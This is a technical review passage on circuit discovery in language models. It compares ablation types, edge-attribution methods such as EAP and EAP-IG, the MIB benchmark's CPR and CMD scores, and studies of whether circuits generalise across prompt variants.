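The patching and zero-ablation scores differed even more for a circuit that makes Qwen-2.5 1.5B refuse harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and benign requests by patching, but scored −2.61 by zero ablation. In isolation, it leaned towards complying with harmful requests more than the full model did with benign ones.

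Patching is an easier test because it leaves in place information the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports that good scores were much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation. However, the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying on inspection, and mean ablation led to much more complete ones.

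A low score under zero ablation is harder to interpret, however, because it could mean either that the circuit lacks something important or that the zeros disrupted the remaining components. High scores can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to languages with little training data, compared its circuits with a set of heads labelled "near-zero". In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only the near-zero heads preserved accuracy well in several languages, but removing them did much less harm than removing the circuit. The high score may therefore reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that interfered with the task.

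*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation to check whether its conclusions depended on that choice. It also describes optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies an ablation and a metric. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." In IOI, for example, they recommend zero ablation for explaining how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation for explaining only how it chooses between the names. They support the argument with small models compiled from known programs, in which different ablations require different edges.

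A commenter on their post objected that the example doesn't specify which data the mean is computed over. A mean over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does, while a mean over IOI-like prompts preserves it. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise. A researcher therefore has to specify the reference prompts as well as the type of ablation.

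Another comment argued that a clear enough question determines which ablation is correct. For example, someone who asks what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues replied that this was the point they had been trying to make. On this view, two different scores for the same circuit need not contradict each other, because they can answer different questions. It is a problem, though, if a paper reports one of them as the circuit's faithfulness without saying which question it answers.

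Some choices follow from how the researcher describes the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and taking token positions into account if the circuit specifies them. For other choices, such as whether to ablate with a mean or with values from single prompts, they see no generally correct answer and ask researchers to describe exactly what they did. For a mean, the description should include which prompts the researcher used, how many there were, and whether the researcher averaged within each template.

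Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual largely defines the task. They say that if the corrupted prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object. MIB's fixed counterfactuals make scores comparable within the benchmark, but a different set could produce a different ranking.

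A more precise name for the circuit can also help. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* studies refusal by comparing a model's responses to a harmful prompt before and after removing an internal direction associated with refusal. The circuit shows how the model carries out refusal once that direction is present, but not necessarily how the prompt produces the direction. The paper therefore calls it a "reconstruction circuit", and uses separate experiments with different instructions to study how the behaviour arises from the input.

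## How do benchmarks rank automated discovery methods?

A circuit's score depends heavily on the test procedure, so a benchmark that compares discovery methods has to fix the procedure and vary only the method. Most current methods score each edge by its estimated importance, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Benchmarks then compare that circuit with one that people found by hand or one that researchers built into a model, or they measure its faithfulness.

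### How the methods score edges

The most direct method patches one edge at a time and records the change in the metric. In GPT-2 small, this takes 32,491 runs for every prompt. ACDC deletes unimportant edges as it goes, so each later test runs on a partly ablated model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with a straight-line estimate. Let z_u and z′_u be the outputs of node u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let L be a loss, such as the logit difference multiplied by −1. The score of the edge from u to v is

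EAP(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(clean)

where ∇_v L(clean) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The first factor is how far patching would move the signal on the edge. The second is how fast the loss changes as that signal moves. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The estimate fails where the gradient is flat. Suppose the logit difference rises in step with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays constant. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the logit difference by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs:

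EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∇_v L( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) )

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the embeddings, five steps place it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying this by the activation's change of 2 gives an estimated drop of 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1.

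EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the clean output as the loss. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP scores every edge 0. EAP-IG uses blended inputs, where the gradient is not zero.

EAP-IG takes about m times as long as EAP, and Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The exact path may not matter much. They also tried averaging just the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG did better than this on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Mueller and colleagues refer to EAP-IG as EAP-IG-inputs, to distinguish it from EAP-IG-activations, which blends activations inside the model. EAP-IG-activations has to treat each layer separately, so its running time also grows with the number of layers.

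Learned masks give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the experimenter ablates it. Training adjusts all these numbers together to keep the ablated model's output close to the original, while a penalty pushes as many edges as possible out of the circuit. The method therefore evaluates edges in combination, which EAP does not. It also needs a lot of memory. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the mask method that Mueller and colleagues tested, did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models.

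### From scores to a circuit

The highest-scoring edges may not connect to form a circuit, so Hanna and colleagues build circuits backwards from the logits, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a route to the output, but some may receive nothing from the input. A head with no incoming edges would carry only corrupted information, so they remove such heads before testing.

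On subject-verb agreement, this step removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which much of the model depends on.

### Overlap with a hand-found circuit

EAP works well by the older standard, because its circuits contain most of the components that people had found by hand for IOI and Greater-Than, and relatively few others. But Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

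One circuit can have higher overlap than another and still be less faithful, because overlap counts every component equally, while the model may depend on a few connections far more than on the rest. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. Using the manual IOI circuit as the reference makes this problem worse because it leaves out all the MLP layers, so a method gets no credit for including them.

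Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of nodes two circuits had in common and how faithful one was on the other's task. Much of this correlation comes from circuits that share almost no nodes, which rarely work on each other's tasks. At intermediate levels, overlap predicts faithfulness poorly. The circuits for capitals and hypernyms had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The hypernym circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernyms. Overlap can't predict both results because it is the same in both directions.

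### Circuits that researchers built in

Hand-found circuits may also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose circuit is known in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step of the program.

Even when a model has a built-in circuit, the edges that the circuit needs can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, a compiled model that reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". This can happen whenever an edge carries the same value on every prompt, because patching the edge then changes nothing, while setting it to zero may ruin the calculation. A discovery method can thus lose points for omitting an edge that its type of ablation could not reveal. A benchmark with a built-in circuit therefore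 has to state which type of ablation its list of edges is correct for.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise that uses gradient descent to train a small transformer to implement a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues used this approach to train a six-layer model with four heads per layer to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

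They score each method on this model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Because a method loses points for every true edge it ranks low, AUROC also tests completeness, which is impractical to measure in an ordinary model. However, the result comes from one small model trained specifically to have a tidy circuit.

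### CPR and CMD

For ordinary models, MIB relies on faithfulness. A single circuit would be a poor basis for comparison, since one method might look better with 100 edges and another with 1,000. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at many sizes and combine the results. If k is the share of the model's edges in circuit C_k, and f is the normalised faithfulness score with the fully ablated model as its zero point, then

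CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, f, at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines.

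The table gives a shorter, invented example with two methods.

| Share of edges | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each stretch of the curve contributes its width times its average height. For method A,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.07

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25

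Method B has a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.09. Method A scores better on CPR because its circuit with half the edges outperforms the full model, and it scores worse on CMD for the same reason.

A method's CPR and CMD also come from two separate series of circuits, built from the same edge scores. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, which favours edges that help the model give the right answer. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest scores in absolute value.

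*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a component that strongly opposes the right answer, because the component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

For example, suppose four edges contribute +3, −2.5, +2 and +1 to a logit difference of 3.5. A method that ranks them correctly by size gets a two-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.5, or 14% of the full model's. A method that misses the negative edge gets 5, or 143%, which is closer to 100%. With three edges, the correct ranking is closer, at 71% compared with 171%. The objection therefore applies mainly to circuits too small to include the positive edges that offset the negative one.

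### How much large circuits count

Small circuits have little influence on either score. Both scores integrate over the share of edges on a linear scale, so the range from 50% to 100% makes up half the axis, while the range from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than a hundredth. The table shows how much weight each of MIB's circuit sizes gets when straight lines join the points.

| Circuit size | Weight |
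|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes together) | 3.4% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The published scores for random circuits fit these weights. A random circuit should recover almost nothing until it contains nearly the whole model. If its faithfulness is 0 at the first nine sizes and 1 at the last, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report exactly these values for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. Their diagram explaining the scores instead spaces the sizes logarithmically, which would count each factor of ten equally. With that spacing, the same circuits would get a CPR of about 0.05.

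The weights can rank a method that finds small circuits below one that doesn't. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing below 10% of the edges and match the model perfectly from there on, giving a CMD of 0.07. Another method's circuits match the model at every size except 50%, where they overshoot by a fifth. Its CMD is 0.08, so it ranks lower, although only this method finds a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges because larger ones are hard to interpret. MIB's scores reveal very little about circuits of that size, and a researcher who wants one can learn more from the faithfulness curve itself.

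### What MIB found

MIB's usual metric compares the right answers to the clean and corrupted prompts, so it can't be applied as defined to IOI, where the corrupted prompt has no right answer. In MIB's example, Nick offers John a nail in the clean prompt, and Bob makes the offer in the corrupted one. The natural pair to score is "John" and "Nick", the indirect object and subject of the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues score this pair with the same kind of corruption.

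The next table covers the three task-model combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method, plus the model with the built-in circuit. Cells for ordinary models give CMD, then CPR. The "values" in the first column are those the method uses to ablate edges during its search. The final test always uses values from the corrupted prompt.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Built-in circuit (AUROC) |
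|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted-prompt values | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.71 |
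| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average. Across all 11 combinations of task and model, its mean CPR is 1.56, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for EAP. Its lead on CMD is much smaller, with means of 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG-activations. EAP-IG-activations comes third only because of its scores on the two sets of ARC science questions in Llama, and it is slightly ahead of EAP-IG-inputs on the other nine combinations.

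#### Edges and nodes

Circuits made of edges get better CMD scores than circuits made of nodes, largely because MIB measures size in edges and counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a single early head would exceed MIB's four smallest circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues therefore let node methods select single dimensions of a component's output, each of which counts as a fraction of the component's edges. Node methods still can't keep one of a component's outgoing edges and drop the others.

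Node methods have higher CPR than edge methods on the colour questions. In Llama, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge method EAP-IG-inputs. Edge methods are generally better at finding circuits that imitate the model, but their advantage is less consistent when the goal is to find circuits that answer well.

#### The type of ablation

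EAP usually works better with values from the corrupted prompt than with mean values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD is 0.03 with corrupted-prompt values and 0.29 with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also uses corrupted-prompt values and because those values isolate the difference between the two prompts more precisely.

The model with the built-in circuit helps separate these reasons, since AUROC involves no ablation at test time. On this model, EAP does slightly better with means (0.78) than with corrupted-prompt values (0.73). This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from using the same ablation for the search and the test.

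#### Masks and methods without patching

The learned mask ranks very differently under CPR and CMD. On IOI, its CMD of 0.03 is close to the best in both models, but its CPR is just under 1, far behind the leaders. The mask is trained to reproduce the full model's output, and a perfect copy of the model has a CPR of 1. To score higher, circuits have to favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. EAP-IG-inputs reaches 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the size-weighted average logit difference of the smaller circuits must be almost four times the full model's.

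The information flow routes method uses no corrupted prompt. It keeps an edge if the earlier component's output closely resembles the later component's input. It usually beats random circuits, but on IOI its CMD is worse than random in both Gemma-2 (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama (0.83 against 0.74). Resemblance between two vectors is evidently a poor indicator of whether the model uses the connection to choose a name.

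#### Why exact patching doesn't always win

Exact patching does not always score better than EAP, even though EAP only approximates it. Exact patching has the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the lowest CMD and the highest CPR. But in Qwen, its CMD is 0.49 on IOI and 0.36 on the colour questions, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for EAP.

One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. A deeper problem is that it measures each edge alone, while a circuit test ablates thousands of edges together. If two edges form an OR gate, both score 0, so both are left out of the circuit and the behaviour fails. Scoring edges separately can't be the full explanation, however, because EAP does it too, and UGS, which considers edges jointly, doesn't come first either.

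Hanna and colleagues found further evidence that a good circuit doesn't require accurate estimates. EAP and EAP-IG had about equally large errors relative to exact patching. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact scores (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was generally better only among the top 50 or so edges. Most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter, so a method can rank them badly and still produce a faithful circuit if it gets the few critical ones right.

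Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 on the built-in circuit is harder to explain. It means that exact patching usually ranks an edge outside the circuit above one inside it. Too few examples would add noise, but noise should move the score towards 0.5. Perhaps many true edges have negative effects, or the trained model also uses edges that its designers didn't intend.

Methods rank differently when scored against the built-in circuit than when scored on faithfulness. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on CPR and CMD, but five other methods, including plain EAP, beat it on AUROC.

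#### Public and private test sets

Mueller and colleagues also report results on the private test set, where CMD scores are mostly similar to those on the public set. CPR scores differ sharply for Llama on the harder ARC questions. EAP-IG-inputs falls from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, and EAP falls from 0.82 to 0.26, close to the random score of 0.25. Both sets contain 586 questions of the same kind, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Rankings on that task are best left out of comparisons until someone explains the difference.

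### The 2025 shared task and later results

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Two teams improved how researchers combine or select attribution scores, and the third scored whole paths. None of the teams proposed a replacement for attribution scores on every task.

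Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give to each edge. They also tried weighted averages, maximums and minimums, but the plain mean worked best. Their sequential ensemble starts training a mask from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, so the mask converges faster. A hybrid averages the three sets of attribution scores with those from the mask.

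Nikankin and colleagues focused on how to choose a circuit's edges once they have been scored. They noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of the training data and negative on others, so they resampled the data repeatedly and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. They replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, which treats edge selection as a single optimisation problem.

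Brunello and colleagues' *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) introduces the third team's method, which scores complete paths from the input embeddings to the logits. The method can remove the effect of one path without disturbing others that share some of its edges. On IOI, it recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had described.

Arad and colleagues say that all their results come from the private test set, but the baseline scores in their tables are identical to the public-test scores that Mueller and colleagues published. The table below instead compares the entries on IOI with Mueller and colleagues' private-test baselines.

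| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD / CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 |
| Exact patching (baseline) | 0.01 / 2.39 | 0.48 / 1.20 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 |

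The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in both models. In GPT-2 small, it is well ahead of EAP-IG-inputs but only 0.04 ahead of exact patching. It is useful because it roughly matches exact patching where exact patching works well and still performs well in Qwen, where exact patching does not. CMD on IOI has almost no room left to improve, and differences of 0.01 are too small to rank methods that the teams may have run on different samples.

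The method with improved edge selection matches the EAP-IG-inputs baseline on CPR in these two models and beats it in Llama, with 2.39 against 2.04. Arad and colleagues describe its CMD scores as especially strong, and on most tasks they are, but on the colour questions in Llama its CMD is 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Path scoring does well on the best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, but is not much better than random on the same task in Qwen.

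Arad and colleagues find no clear winner because the best method depends on which score is used. They did not compare running times. Many entries cover only some of the tasks and models, possibly because the teams lacked the computing power to run the rest. Averaging each method's available results would therefore compare methods on different sets of tasks.

MIB's leaderboard, which stayed open after the competition, computes its overall score by applying a sigmoid function to each result and then averaging, so that one very large CPR can't dominate. The sigmoid also compresses differences in CMD. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50, and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.68.

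In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used the MIB benchmark to test RelP, which changes how the backward pass treats some of the model's nonlinear steps before computing edge scores. On Llama-3.1, averaged over three runs, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The comparison used the baselines from the original MIB paper, so it doesn't show whether RelP would also beat the methods from the shared task.

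## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold for others?

Researchers usually search for a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on more prompts of the same kind. They can't tell from a good score on that test whether the circuit still works when the sentences are worded differently, whether a fresh sample of the same kind of sentence would yield the same circuit, or whether a circuit with a higher faithfulness score is really better than one with a lower score. The answers can differ. For example, a circuit's edges might change a great deal from sample to sample while every version does the task equally well.

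### The IOI circuit with repeated names

The three-step algorithm for IOI gives no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on such prompts but didn't run their circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did run the circuit on such prompts, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", which makes "Mary" the most frequent name. They used 200 prompts of each type.

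| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens each time the prompt repeats her name, but the circuit's preference hardly changes. The circuit therefore still gets the right answer on prompts where the algorithm it is thought to implement should fail, but it no longer describes what the model does.

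The cause is how the experimenters test the circuit. The published circuit specifies token positions, and only the second "John" has a route through the duplicate token heads to the end of the prompt. Ablating everything outside the circuit replaces the matching information about the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit then lacks the information that "Mary" is repeated, so it suppresses only "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and trace it through individual heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention.

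To find out how the model itself handles these prompts, they restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. The original circuit had 110 edges, and this added 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62 on DoubleIO and 0.97 on TripleIO, each a little under 80% of the model's. They also repeated the path patching search on the new prompts and found no further heads worth adding.

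Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair for its 26 heads, which are the same in all three circuits, but not for the circuit as originally published. Without the additional edges, that circuit overstates the model's preference on TripleIO by a factor of 2.6. Comparing only the heads would show no difference between the circuits.

### Seven versions of the task

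With automated methods, researchers can find a separate circuit for each wording and test it on the others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this for seven versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The versions are:

- ABBA order, BABA order and a mixture of the two
- a passive version, "John was given drink by", in which the answer is now the giver
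- a version with an extra sentence about Mary, as in DoubleIO
- a version with three people, two of whom act together
- a version with letters instead of names, as in "Person X"

The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits on 600 prompts of each version and tested the circuits on 200 others. Every circuit had 5% of the model's edges, so none could score better just by being larger. The table shows some of the normalised faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small.

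| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | BABA | Passive | Three people | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, far below the 0.85 of the circuit found on BABA. But the BABA circuit does almost as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit. Exact patching of each edge gives the same asymmetry. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores 0.54 and the BABA circuit 0.94, while on ABBA prompts the ABBA circuit scores 0.87 and the BABA circuit 0.93.

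A circuit found on one version of the prompts sometimes scores higher on another version than the circuit found on those prompts. On passive prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.85 and the passive circuit scores 0.52. Across all seven versions, the circuit from another version scores higher in 12 of the 42 comparisons. Discovery therefore doesn't just fit each circuit as closely as possible to its own prompts, and a circuit can appear to transfer well because the circuit it is compared with is poor.

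The version with the extra sentence about Mary doesn't reproduce the overshoot seen with DoubleIO. The circuit found on the mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts scores 0.61 on this version, compared with 0.73 on its own prompts. The overshoot is probably absent because the corrupted prompt here changes only the second "John", so the earlier mentions of "Mary" keep their normal activations even outside the circuit.

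GPT-2 small gets only 60.8% of the three-person prompts right, so its circuits' low scores on them may partly reflect how badly the model does the task. Llama gets them all right, and its results are clearer. Changing the name order or using the passive makes little difference, with scores between 0.85 and 1.02. But the circuit found on two-person prompts scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts. The circuit found on three-person prompts scores 0.98 on both, perhaps because the harder version uses most of what the easier one needs.

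To allow for chance, the researchers estimated how much each score varied when they resampled the test prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit fell short of the target version's own circuit by more than that variation. Across the three models, they tested 21 pairs of IOI versions. Circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for four. Replacing names with letters caused failures in both directions in every model.

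Across four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and seven neither way. All nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred both ways, so changing the prompts does not always matter. The test accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit, so a second circuit found on a fresh sample of ABBA prompts might transfer better or worse than the first.

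#### Mixing prompts that need different circuits

A circuit found on a mixture of prompt types can combine separate mechanisms, which a researcher who saw only that circuit and its scores could mistake for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives an example from GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts and repeated sequences. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI, and the circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on sequences. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both. Of its edges, 39% occurred only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 27% in both.

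With plain EAP, two of the nine task pairs didn't show this pattern. In one of them, the mixed circuit was good at arithmetic but recovered almost nothing of the other task.

One possible remedy is to group prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs of versions where circuits failed to transfer in either direction, this grouping mostly separated the two versions. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different versions. For pairs where circuits transferred in at least one direction, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split.

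### Fresh samples of the same prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures how much a circuit changes when it is found on a different sample of prompts from the same template. The experiments cover subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, keeping different templates separate, and found a circuit for each sample. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 70 have an index of 70/130, or 0.54.

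The paper attributes part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, which treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at each step. A new method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in that step. If a_k is the activation after k of K steps and g_k is the gradient there, the two scores are

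EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} g_k

CEAP = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the metric rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Over four steps, the activation goes from 0 to 1.1, then to 2, where it remains. The gradients at the start of the four steps are 1, 0, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over that step, which gives 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, much closer to the true change of 1. In the experiments, circuits from CEAP overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful.

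Better scoring doesn't remove the effect of wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The paper argues that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be expressed in countless ways.

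Whether a circuit holds across prompts could matter to anyone who wants to control a model by changing that circuit. In one case, a circuit from one prompt that should encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs when patched on another prompt. Showing that two circuits compute different things requires testing each on the other's prompts, because low overlap between them isn't enough evidence.

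### Different edges that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such tests on their copying task, in which a model has to continue a repeated sequence of arbitrary words. They kept the template fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

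The table shows the average Jaccard index for circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last two columns come from a separate test. The researchers started with the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, then added the edges it selected in only one. They measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, same condition | Gain, other conditions |
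|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band typically share less than 40% of their combined edges, and circuits from different bands share only slightly less. Yet the circuits do the task about equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, its accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on the original sample.

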